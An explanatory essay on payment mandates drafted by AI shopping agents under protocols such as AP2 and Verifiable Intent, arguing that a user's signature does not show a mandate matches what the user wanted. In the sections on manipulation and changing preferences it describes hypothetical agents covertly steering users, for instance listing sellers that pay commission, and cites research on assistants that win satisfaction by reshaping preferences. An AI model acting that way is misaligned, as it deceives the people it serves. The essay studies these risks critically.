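# Mandates Drafted by AI Agents: When the Agent Writes the Limits Its User Signs

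## What a mandate is and who writes it

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) that takes actions as well as producing text. It searches the web, fills in forms, calls other companies' software and, increasingly, spends money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When a principal asks an agent to restock the kitchen or book a trip, the seller receives an order from software, and the order itself doesn't prove that anybody wanted it.

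A mandate supplies at least some of that proof. It is a signed record of what an agent may do for its principal and within what limits: what it may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The agent presents the mandate to the shop and the bank, and they check the purchase against it. Until now, a simpler signal was enough. Fourez (2026) points out in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that a tap of the card or a click on "buy" showed every party what the customer had chosen. That signal is missing when an agent does the clicking, perhaps days after the request and while the customer is asleep.

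The signature on a mandate is digital. The signer holds two linked numbers called keys. The private key stays secret, typically inside a phone or a company's secure hardware, and the public key can be shared with anyone. Software combines the private key with a text to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that exact text. If someone changes $200 to $2,000 afterwards, the check fails. A bank can therefore tell that whoever controls the private key approved the text, but not who wrote it or whether the signer would have chosen those words.

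In the main designs of 2026, the agent writes a draft, meaning the mandate text before anyone has approved it, and the principal approves the draft. This arrangement looks sensible because nobody is going to type a mandate by hand. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for a payment protocol that Google started, contains a sample mandate for buying one pair of gold sneakers. It consists of a type code, two timestamps in seconds, the agent's public key, and a list of constraints in a fixed format, with hashes (short fingerprints computed from pieces of data) in place of the shoe and the shop. The shoe's identifier is "supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0".

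The format of a mandate is an obstacle, but a decent form could hide it. A harder problem is that people ask for things in terms that no bank or shop can enforce. McGuinness, who writes proposals for internet authorisation standards, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to "prepare the renewal notes for these accounts". Enforcement software cannot approve or refuse that request, because it approves specific operations on specific resources under specific conditions. Something has to translate the request first. A user who did this themselves, by looking up sellers, comparing cancellation terms and settling on a deadline, would have done much of the job they wanted to hand over.

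A user might tell an agent, "book me somewhere quiet near the conference for three nights, about $200 a night". That sentence is the original request. It has to be turned into a written mandate before it can be signed, and the user does not do that writing.

### How AP2 turns a draft into a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, builds the order and makes the purchase. The credential provider supplies the means of payment after verifying that this agent may use it. The merchant, here a hotel or a booking site, verifies that the agent may buy these particular items and completes the order. The merchant payment processor handles the money on the merchant's side and verifies that the payment credential fits this order. The trusted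 surface is the screen where the user reads and approves the mandate. One company can play several or all of these roles, as long as it takes on the duties of each.

For the hotel request the process runs as follows.

1. The agent works out what the user wants and composes the content of two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Nobody has picked a hotel yet, so both are open mandates: they set limits on a future purchase that the user will not see before it happens. The agent's public key goes into the text, so that no other software can use the mandates.
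2. The agent passes this content to the trusted surface, which displays it.
3. The user approves. The trusted surface obtains the signature and returns the signed mandates to the agent, which stores them.
4. The agent shops. When it has settled on a room, the merchant sends it a signed description of the order.
5. The agent now composes closed mandates, each tied to this one order by a hash of the merchant's description, and signs them with its own key. The user takes no part in this step.
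6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares the two and releases a payment credential. The merchant then receives that credential with the checkout mandates and makes its own comparison, constraint by constraint. If the open mandate contains a type of constraint that the merchant's software does not recognise, the check fails.
7. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. The agent narrows or retires the open mandate accordingly. It may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, a rule that stops one approval from paying for two hotels.

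AP2 also has a shorter route, called "Human Present", in which the user waits, looks at the finished order and approves the closed mandates directly. Drafting matters less there, because the user sees the specific hotel and price and can refuse the order. The longer route, "Human Not Present", is newer. Google presented it as a main addition in version 0.2, and gave the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Under an open mandate the user approves only the limits, so the person or program that wrote them has already decided much of what can happen next.

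Of the five roles, only the trusted surface is barred from using language models. AP2 calls a role "agentic" if an LLM handles the messages going in or out of it. Merchants, credential providers and payment processors may be agentic or not, and the shopping agent almost certainly is. The trusted surface must run on deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that gives the same output for the same input, and may not delegate any of its processing to an LLM. This rule rests on the premise that an agent is a potential attacker, whether through its own error or because someone has manipulated it. If a language model also ran the approval screen, it could show the user one set of limits and submit another for signature, either because it had misread the request or because an outsider had tricked it. Deterministic code can at least display the content it receives the same way every time.

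The trusted surface displays what the agent gives it. In one of AP2's worked examples, the agent supplies two separate objects in its request to the surface. The first holds the wording for the confirmation screen: a merchant's name, a total of $150, and a table with one row, for an adult Holland Lop rabbit. The second holds the machine-readable mandate content.

The meaning of "signed" also depends on which of two arrangements permitted by AP2 is used. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface holds, and merchants rely on the issuer to ensure that the surface creates mandates only after proper consent. In the other, merchants trust the company that provides the agent. That company runs the trusted surface as "another, deterministic, part of their application" and signs the mandate with its own key after the user approves it. The company must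 keep the agent from accessing the key. Under this arrangement, "the user signed it" means that the agent's provider vouches that the user approved the mandate.

### Where the protocols begin

All of this begins only once a draft exists. AP2 has two sentences on how the draft is written. The shopping agent assembles the contents of the mandates after determining what the user wants, and "the exact details of how this is achieved is outside of the scope". The protocol has no rule about which parts of the request must appear in the draft, what the agent may add, or what it should do when the request leaves something unspecified.

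Related proposals also start with the agent describing the task or the user's intent. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), the agent's software submits a task description, and a server derives permissions from it by a method that the proposal deliberately leaves unstandardised. In *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the agent proposes what it intends to do, and an authority approves and adds to the proposal. In American Express's Intent Intelligence framework, published in October 2026, the customer signs off on the intent that the agent has captured. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the design works regardless of which party captures the intent.

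The omission is understandable, because a payment protocol has to specify things that software at two different companies can check and get the same answer. Both companies' software can check that the closed mandate costs no more than the open mandate allows, but they can't be relied on to agree about whether the open mandate is a good reading of what the customer typed, since different companies will build agents that read requests in different ways. A standard that tried to define a good reading might never have been released.

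AP2 describes the constraints as a way for verifiers to confirm that a purchase matches "the User's intent", but a verifier only compares the text of the closed mandate with the text of the open one. If the agent misread the request when it wrote the open mandate, every later check will pass and confirm the misreading. Under the more carefully worded rules for disputes, mandates whose signatures and hashes all check out can serve as evidence of what the user and each role "saw", which falls well short of showing what the user meant.

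### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that it developed with Google. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes a tamper-resistant record that links the identity of the cardholder who authorised the agent, the cardholder's instructions, and the dealings between agent and merchant that ended in a purchase. Consumers, merchants and card-issuing banks can all rely on the record in a dispute. Each party sees only the part it needs through selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal some fields and hide the rest without invalidating the signature. Verifiable Intent does not depend on AP2 and can work with other protocols.

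Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent that consent as evidence, so that a bank can check it without relying on the agent company's private logs. Fourez says the record captures the consumer's "specific instructions", while Kaushik describes it as evidence of what the user "actually approved". What the user approved matches the instructions only if the draft got them right, and Fourez notes that the agent interprets the instructions before acting on them.

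Both designs are now with the FIDO Alliance, the industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the user's own device. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as initial contributions. Its Payments Technical Working Group is responsible for the work, and according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), the group's chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how agents sign in to services for their users.

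As of early December 2026, the FIDO Alliance appears to have published no draft or final specification from this work. According to its status page, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group is developing its specifications, with the two contributions as a foundation to evaluate and build on. The page lists the group's subjects as secure delegation, verifiable authorisation and trusted transaction execution. Mandate drafting is not listed, though the group could still address it.

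EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, also published a draft framework on 1 September and took comments until the end of that month. EMVCo (2026) proposes complementing Verifiable Intent with Intent Services, a shared layer where the parties to a payment can register a consumer's intent, look it up and track it over time. This would help with recurring purchases or a budget spread over several purchases. The framework again concerns intent that somebody has already written out.

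There is no agreement yet on what evidence an agent should have to produce. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), a report from the FIDO Alliance's autumn conference, describes a market in which there are ideas about how to deliver and trace evidence, but which evidence to require, and when, is still undecided. NIST, the US standards agency, asked in February for comments on the identity and authorisation of agents and received around 650 replies by email, most with dozens of pages attached.

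### The hotel draft

Here is a draft an agent might write for the hotel request. It is in plain words, though a real mandate would be code, and the sellers and figures are invented.

| Clause | What the agent drafts | What the user had said |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | One room, one guest, three nights during the conference, within one mile of the venue | "Three nights" and "near the conference". The mile and the single guest are the agent's |
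| Nightly cap | At most $220 a night, before taxes and fees | "About $200 a night". The $220 and the treatment of taxes are the agent's |
| Allowed sellers | Booking site A, booking site B, hotel chain C's own website | **Never mentioned** |
| Refund rule | The agent may book a non-refundable rate | **Never mentioned** |
| Expiry | Seven days after approval | **Never mentioned** |
| (No clause) | | "Somewhere quiet" |

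The user never mentioned three of the five clauses, and the other two contain numbers that the user never gave. The agent could have written all of them in good faith. A list of allowed merchants is one of the two constraints in AP2's sneaker sample. An expiry date is good practice, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that still lets the agent finish the task. The sneaker mandate lasts exactly an hour. Whether seven days is short enough for a hotel depends on how long the search should take, which the agent itself estimates.

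The agent could not have avoided these choices by leaving clauses out, because a mandate has some effect even on points the original request doesn't cover, and whoever writes the draft picks that effect. A draft with no refund rule lets the agent book a non-refundable room, as the draft above does, but without stating this to the user. If the draft has no list of sellers, the agent can buy from any seller.

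The agent's choice of nightly cap is the easiest to put a price on. The agent could turn "about $200" into a hard limit of $200, which would rule out a perfect room at $204, or into a limit of $220 or $250. The user may also have meant $200 with everything included, or may not have thought about it. If the cap is $220 before taxes and fees, and these add 15 per cent, a room at the cap costs $253 a night and $759 for the stay, compared with the $600 that the request would suggest to most people. The purchase would still be within the mandate.

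The word "quiet" is also missing from the mandate. Under AP2 anyone can define a new kind of constraint, but they have to supply a unique name for it, a data format and an algorithm that evaluates it. A refund rule could meet those conditions easily, but quiet is much harder to define this way. An agent could substitute something measurable, such as a minimum score for noise in guest reviews, but a merchant whose software did not recognize that constraint would have to reject the booking. The agent is therefore likely to do what the table shows, and consider quiet while it searches but leave it out of the mandate. A non-refundable room above a nightclub, at $219 a night from booking site B, would then pass every check.

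The user might have little recourse afterwards. American Express says it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. But according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the company warns that claims may not be available where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Quiet" seems similarly subjective. American Express has yet to publish the full terms.

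## When a signed mandate reflects what the person wants

The user who asked for "somewhere quiet" could end up in a non-refundable room above a nightclub, under a mandate that passes every check. This could happen even though nobody forged a signature or lied, and the user approved the text. Tracing the user's wish through each stage to the signed record helps show what went wrong.

### The steps from wish to record

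The user tells the agent part of what they want. The agent writes a draft from those words, and the trusted surface displays it. The user forms some understanding of the draft, and then a key signs the text. What the user wanted can be altered at each of these steps, and again after signing, when the agent presents the mandate to the hotel.

| Handover | What could go wrong with the hotel | Does the signature guard against it? |
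|---|---|---|
| From what the user wants to what they say | They want to sleep well before giving a talk, and say only "quiet" | No |
| From what they say to what the agent drafts | "About $200" becomes a cap of $220 before taxes | No |
| From the draft to the screen | The code permits non-refundable rates, but the words on the screen leave this out | No, this depends on the trusted surface |
| From the screen to what the user understands | They take $220 to be the full price | No |
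| From what they approve to what the key signs | The software signs a different text | No, this depends on the trusted surface |
| From the signed text to what the hotel receives | Somebody changes $220 to $320 | **Yes** |

The signature also keeps strangers from issuing mandates in the user's name. But no software checks whether the user said what they meant, whether the agent's draft matches what they said, or whether they understood what they read.

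*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026), a security study of an earlier version of AP2, identifies drafting as the weak point, because the same language model interprets the request and writes the mandate. The experiments were small, with ten trials per condition on a single model, but this point follows from the design and doesn't need an experiment.

A user who has signed for a finished order can't easily deny that the surface displayed it, but they may have looked only at the price or not been paying attention. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, therefore overstates what the signature proves when it says that such a user cannot deny having seen the order.

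### What makes a mandate faithful

A mandate is faithful if its limits match what the principal wants and would stand by once informed.

Let M be the set of purchases an open mandate permits, and W the set the user would stand by if they knew the relevant facts. The mandate matches what the user wants perfectly when the two sets are the same. It is too loose if M includes purchases outside W, such as the room above the nightclub, which the agent may book but the user would object to. It can also be too tight, leaving out purchases that are in W. If the mandate sets a hard cap of $200, for example, the agent has to pass up a perfect room at $204 that the user would have been glad to get.

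A mandate usually can't match what the person wants perfectly, because merchants' software cannot check for qualities such as "quiet". Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and a fair test compares a draft with others the agent could have written using constraints that merchants recognise.

"Once informed" needs a limit too, because almost anybody would revise a booking if they knew that the lift was going to break on Tuesday. The definition requires only that the user know which clauses the agent added, what those clauses permit, and roughly what the realistic alternatives would cost, which is about as much as a decent travel agent would mention.

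Some properties that are easier to verify can be mistaken for faithfulness to what the person wants. A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the signing, but it can still contain a misreading of what the person wants. A signature is authentic if it comes from the right person. If a woman's husband picks up her phone and approves a mandate with exactly the limits she wants, the signature isn't authentic, but the mandate is faithful.

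Informed consent, which a user gives when they understand the clauses and freely agree to them, comes closer to showing that a mandate reflects what they want. But a user can understand that a draft permits non-refundable rates, and agree to it, while wishing the agent had written something else. A mandate can also reflect what a user wants without their informed consent. If they approve it without reading it, the agent may still have guessed right on every clause.

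A user's later satisfaction is an unreliable test of whether a mandate reflected what they wanted. Luck affects it, since a broken boiler can spoil a stay booked under a faithful mandate, and a bad mandate can still happen to produce a lovely one. An agent can also raise satisfaction without doing what the user asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, so the assistant would pass a test of later satisfaction, even though this outcome would have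 horrified her when she made the request.

### The argument that a signature is not enough

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A mandate should bind the agent to what the principal wants.
2. The agent chose the mandate's text.
3. The signature shows that the principal assented to what the screen displayed.
4. The choice of text can itself produce that assent.
5. So the signature alone does not show that the mandate is faithful.

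A signature is weaker evidence that a mandate is faithful than it looks, although nearly all signed mandates may still be faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 drafts are faithful, and that users sign 95 per cent of the faithful drafts and 80 per cent of the others. They then sign 66.5 faithful drafts and 24 unfaithful ones, so about 73 per cent of signed mandates are faithful, only slightly more than the 70 per cent of all drafts. If users signed only 10 per cent of the unfaithful drafts, the figure would rise to 96 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often people reject unfaithful drafts, and they may not do so often if the draft's own text helps persuade them to sign.

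All four premises are open to attack.

### Is consent enough?

People often bind themselves to things they don't want. A gym can sign up a new member for a year without asking whether they really want to exercise there for that long. If a mandate had force only when it matched the user's private wishes, no hotel could rely on one, and any user could escape a bill by claiming to have meant something different. On this view, the first premise is too strong, and the user's consent is enough to make a mandate binding.

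This seems right about who should pay the hotel, though the law has its own rules on that. But it doesn't settle whether the agent did its job. Someone whose human assistant booked the room above the nightclub would have to pay for it, and would then complain to the assistant. The protocols are also meant to record more than consent. The overview of AP2 describes an open mandate as capturing "the user's constraints and goals", but a user can agree to a mandate that doesn't describe their goals accurately.

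A signature shows that the user preferred this draft to the alternative they faced, which is usually starting again or going without. It doesn't show whether they would have preferred a draft with a $200 cap and refundable rooms, because they never saw one. A defender of signatures could argue that signing reveals people's goals, since a competent adult would refuse terms they disliked, but this holds only for the choice the user was given. Sometimes the signature shows even less than the third premise implies. When the agent's provider signs with its own key, the hotel has only the provider's word that the user approved.

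### Banks and lawyers write for their clients too

Hardly anyone writes their own mortgage or will. If a signature is enough for a mortgage, it's odd to require more for a mandate to book three nights in a hotel just because software wrote it.

Signing a mandate drafted by an agent is comparable to signing a will drafted by a lawyer or a mortgage drafted by a bank, but in those cases people rely on more than the signature. Nobody treats the signature on a will as sufficient evidence of what the client wanted. The lawyer asks questions, keeps a note of the instructions, and owes duties to the client. A bank owes its borrower less, but it uses the same mortgage form for thousands of customers, so regulators and journalists can read it and complain. An agent may write a new mandate for each request, and perhaps nobody but the user will ever read it.

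The agent also didn't choose all of the text. "Three nights" came from the user, and a provider might supply standard clauses for its agent to fill in. In that case the provider, rather than the user, made some of the choices.

### Preferences that form during drafting

The fourth premise needs evidence that the way someone asks about a preference can change the answer, and psychologists have a lot of it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes from two decades of research that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than simply reporting ones they already had.

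One of the experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, such as these two:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People ought to rank them the same way whether they are choosing or pricing, but they didn't. When they chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

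The same thing happens outside gambling. In another study that Slovic reviews, 67 per cent of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the programmes seem equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The proposed explanation is that people who are choosing look for a good reason, which favours the most important attribute, while people who are filling in a number work out a trade-off.

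The agent could draft the hotel mandate honestly in either of two ways. It could ask, "What's the most you'd pay per night?" and write the answer in as the cap. Or it could show the user a $190 room on a main road and a $235 room facing a courtyard, ask which they'd prefer, and set the cap accordingly. If the pattern in these experiments carries over, the first method will draw the user's attention to the money and the second to the quiet. The same user could then sign a $200 cap under the first method and a $240 cap under the second. We can only guess that the pattern carries over, because none of these studies involved mandates.

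Many economists doubted that preference reversals were real. David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the suspicion that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found the reversals. Slovic reports that two later teams eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A weekly grocery order offers repetition and some feedback, so a user may well learn which limits suit them. Someone who books one conference hotel a year gets much less practice.

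This evidence supports the fourth premise but casts doubt on the first. Slovic quotes a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". If the user's preferences are like that, the user had no wish before the draft for the mandate to match, so the mandate can't meet the definition of a faithful one.

This is plainly wrong for some clauses, since the user already knew that they wanted three nights and when the conference was. For the rest, the second half of the definition applies, because a person can stand by a preference they formed five minutes ago. Slovic describes how he and two colleagues reached a similar position on surveys that ask people to put a price on clean air or wetlands. They argued that survey designers should act like architects building a defensible value, rather than archaeologists uncovering an existing one. A preference built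 this way can still be built badly, even if there was no earlier preference for it to match.

According to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if doctors help construct their patients' preferences while informing them, then the usual picture, in which the doctor supplies facts and the patient decides, cannot justify the patient's consent. MacLean wanted doctors to help construct these preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, through a longer conversation than usual, but he had no simple rules for how to do it.

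So the objection makes the signature look weaker. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, raises the possibility that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. When a user reads a mandate, most of the available cues come from the agent's draft.

The way the alternatives are explained to the user can also shape the user's answer. A user might stand by a $200 nightly cap after one fair explanation and a $240 cap after another. Under the definition, any cap in that range then counts as faithful. The agent still has to pick one, and over three nights the choice could make a difference of up to $120 before taxes.

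### When influence becomes manipulation

An agent can shape what its user wants without doing anything wrong, as teachers do with their students. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort definitions of manipulation by four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They treat covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't.

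An agent can manipulate a user covertly through a mandate even though the trusted surface shows the user the draft. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Suppose the agent lists three sellers because all three pay its provider a commission. The influence is covert if the user can read every name but doesn't know why the agent chose them. Manipulation doesn't require a false statement either. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you truthfully about recent crashes.

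Intent is harder to determine. A definition of manipulation by Susser and co-authors, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, requires the influence to be intentional and covert, and to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. One proposal is that a machine intends a result if it had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions are difficult to establish for a language model because there is no simple way to read how it represents the world. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same framework to regulation, keeps the intent requirement anyway, because intent separates a system that steers people by chance from one that does so systematically. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most recent treatment, puts less weight on secrecy. It defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in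 people's judgment, and describes it as often covert.

A mandate can be unfaithful under any of these definitions even if nobody manipulated the user. An agent might draft a mandate that permits non-refundable rates because it never considered refunds. It has no incentive, plan or secret, but the user can still end up with a booking they can't get refunded. An agent could also use a trick to steer the user towards a refund clause that they would stand by on reflection. That clause would be faithful, though the user would have a complaint about how the agent treated them.

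### Whose wishes count

What the principal wants can change, and the definition doesn't account for this. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences depend on their state of mind, written θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own way of scoring outcomes. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach. One example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scored at each step by his preferences at that step, will convert him if it has more than two steps, because he loses 100 points at the start but gains 100 at every later step.

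They then compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and find problems with all of them. Several translate easily to mandates. Judging the draft by what the user wanted at the start gives the agent less direct reason to change their mind, but it can hold them to a preference that they would have outgrown. It can also still reward influence. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet, so an assistant that serves his original ambition urges him into it, and the change turns him into someone who dislikes the life. Judging the draft by what the user wants at the end gives the agent a free hand to influence them. Judging it by what they would have come to want without the agent gives up on the agent ever improving their thinking. The strictest rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing for every θ:

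EU<sub>θ</sub>(action) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing), for all θ

Here EU is the expected score. This condition protects every version of the person, but in some of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only doing nothing. For a hotel booking it can also be too permissive, because a mediocre mandate passes if every version of the user would prefer it to no hotel. To deal with such cases, Carroll and colleagues add a second condition, that no other permitted action is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest.

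The definition of a faithful mandate corresponds most closely to another rule on Carroll and colleagues' list, which picks one version of the person and judges everything by that version. The definition picks the informed version. Carroll and colleagues object that this kind of choice is a value judgment that mathematics cannot settle. Their objection holds here, so anyone who uses the definition has to defend the choice. That is easier in the hotel example than in Bob's. Learning that refunds cost a little extra does not turn the user into a different person, and their earlier self would probably not object to finding out. The choice would be harder to defend if an agent had drafted somebody's mandates for years and had shaped what they think of as normal. Carroll and colleagues' models are also toy examples with no human data, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

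### Three clauses from the hotel draft

The user never mentioned three of the clauses in the hotel draft, and these can serve as a test of the definition.

The expiry date is a useful clause, though the user had never thought of having the mandate end "seven days after approval". Nearly any user would keep it if told that an old mandate could let the agent book a room after they had made other plans. It therefore counts as faithful, which seems right. A definition that required every clause to match the original request would have excluded it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of the change, and the expiry date would do well on both questions.

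The user accepts the list of sellers only because the agent proposed it, and would have approved booking sites D and E just as readily. Whether this clause is faithful depends on facts the user hasn't seen. If the three sellers cover nearly every hotel in the area at the usual prices, an informed user would keep the list. If they leave out a site where the same rooms cost 10 per cent less, an informed user would want that site added. The user would approve the list in either case, so no one can tell from the approval which case applies.

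The refund rule is the clause the user would reject if they saw an alternative. Suppose a refundable room costs $12 more a night, or $36 for the stay, and the user would gladly pay that because the conference might move. Then the draft is unfaithful on this point, even if the screen showed the rule in full and the user understood it.

This test would be too easy to fail if any imaginable alternative counted, since some alternative would tempt almost anyone. The alternative has to be one that the agent could have written into this mandate and that hotels in the area offer. The casino experiments are another reason for caution. A user who sees the two rates side by side is choosing between them, and people making a choice favour whichever attribute gives them the best reason, which here is probably the refund. If the same user, asked separately what a refund was worth to them, answered "about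 $10", the verdict would be much less clear.

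## Errors and planted instructions in the draft

An agent can get a mandate wrong even when it has no reason to favour anyone. It can omit, widen, narrow or replace a limit the user wanted, or add one that nobody asked for. The hotel draft contains most of these errors. The table below also includes wrong dates, an error the draft doesn't contain but easily could have.

| Error | What the user wanted | What the agent drafts | What happens |
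|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Somewhere quiet | No clause | The room above the nightclub passes every check |
| Widened | About $200 a night | At most $220, before taxes | A room that costs $253 with taxes passes |
| Narrowed | Near the conference | Within one mile | A quiet hotel 1.2 miles away, on a direct tram line, fails |
| Swapped | The nights of this year's conference | The dates on last year's conference page | The agent books a good room for the wrong week |
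| Invented | No preference about sellers | Three permitted sellers | A cheaper room on a fourth site fails |

The mandate is too loose if the agent leaves out or widens a limit, and too tight if the agent narrows one. A swapped limit makes it both, because it permits the wrong week and forbids the right one. An invented limit can only rule out purchases, so it is an error only if the user would have wanted some of them. By that test, the seven-day expiry is not an error, but the list of sellers may be.

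Users usually notice a mandate that is too tight sooner than one that is too loose. When the limits are too tight, the agent comes back with nothing or a merchant's check fails, and somebody looks at the limits again. A mandate that is too loose lets the booking go through, and the user discovers the problem only during the stay, when the room turns out to be above the nightclub. A missing limit is also hard to spot on the approval screen, because the user would have to notice that a line isn't there.

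### Small mistakes in the format

The format of a mandate can also cause errors. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a payment mandate gives its amount in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 means $279.99. But the sample order for the gold sneakers lists their price as 199.0. An agent that copied 199 into the payment amount would authorise only $1.99, and the purchase would fail. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit, so an agent that multiplied by 100, as it would for dollars, would turn a limit of ¥30,000 into ¥3,000,000.

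Empty lists can also cause errors. In version 0.1 of the protocol, the sample agent could leave the list of merchants empty and show it to the user as "Any". In version 0.2, a merchant constraint with an empty list fails for every merchant, so the agent has to omit the constraint to allow any seller. The agent may also have to list the sellers twice, because AP2 has one constraint for permitted merchants in the checkout mandate and another for permitted payees in the payment mandate. If hotel chain C appears only in the first, the agent can order the room but can't pay for it.

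Ordinary testing should catch most of these mistakes. Misreadings of the user are harder to test for, because the software has no correct answer to compare the draft with.

### Guessing or asking

The agent supplied seven details of the hotel draft, from the one-mile radius to the expiry date. If it guesses each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the guesses are independent, it will get all seven right only about 70 per cent of the time.

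The agent could ask the user, but most people would lose patience with seven questions about one hotel booking, so it has to choose which ones to ask. The refund rule is worth asking about, because a wrong guess could cost the user the full $759 if the conference moves. The agent probably doesn't need to ask about the expiry date, since nearly everyone would accept a sensible default.

AP2's developers faced this choice when they wrote instructions for their sample shopping agent, which is demonstration code for other companies. ArthurChiao's *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)* reproduces those instructions. The developers told the agent to ask clarifying questions one at a time, and suggested asking about the item, any preferred merchants or product codes, and whether the user needs to be able to return it. They also told the agent that "it's okay to make reasonable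 assumptions" at first, because the user will see the result and confirm it.

That's a reasonable way to avoid asking the user too many questions, but it relies on the user to catch the wrong guesses. The agent gains little by asking an extra question if it is instructed to rely on confirmation to catch mistakes, and the user may not realise that confirming the summary is their only chance to correct it.

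### The price that AP2's sample agent leaves out

In the same instructions, the developers deliberately keep the user's price preference out of the mandate: "Do not include any user guidance on price in the intent mandate." The agent should instead use that preference to filter the products it recommends.

In version 0.1 of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, the intent mandate recorded what the user wanted to buy. Version 0.2 replaced it with open checkout and payment mandates. In the sample, the agent sends the intent mandate to the merchant as part of its search. Although the user is present throughout and approves the purchase later, the demo's guide, *Agent Payments Protocol Sample*, explains that the intent mandate is used to share "the appropriate information" with merchants' agents.

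ArthurChiao ran the demo in November 2025 and published the messages the agents exchanged. The mandate describes an "espresso coffee maker", requires it to be returnable, allows any merchant and expires after a day. It has no price. The merchant's agent answered with three machines, at $89.99, $249 and $599.99.

The instructions give no reason for leaving the price out, but they do have the agent warn the user that the merchant will see the mandate. Leaving it out probably protects the user's bargaining position. If a hotel's agent can read that a guest will pay up to $220, it has little reason to offer a $185 room at $185. Charging $215 instead would cost the guest an extra $90 over three nights.

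How much harm the missing limit does depends on whether the user sees the order before paying. It does little harm in the coffee-maker demo, because the user sees the order and can refuse the $599.99 machine, and the signed payment records the price they accepted.

It would do much more harm if the agent bought the machine on its own. The user's budget would exist only in the conversation with the agent, where no bank or merchant could check it. If the agent overspent, the user would have no signed limit to point to and would have to rely on the agent company's chat logs. The language model would also be the only thing enforcing the budget, although AP2 treats that model as a potential attacker.

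The documentation for version 0.1 of AP2 came close to this situation. According to ArthurChiao, unattended purchases were meant to use a detailed mandate, signed in advance, with price limits and timing. But a sample message in the documentation contains only a request for "some cool red shoes in my size", a refund requirement and an expiry time. It has no price limit, and the field that would require the user to confirm the order is set to false. In March 2026 ravyg (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed an optional budget field for the intent mandate, so that agents could define and enforce a maximum spend.

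Version 0.2 deals with the problem by splitting the record. The spending limits go in the payment mandate, which AP2 shares with the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant receives only the checkout mandate, so the user can have an enforceable cap of $220 without revealing it to the hotel.

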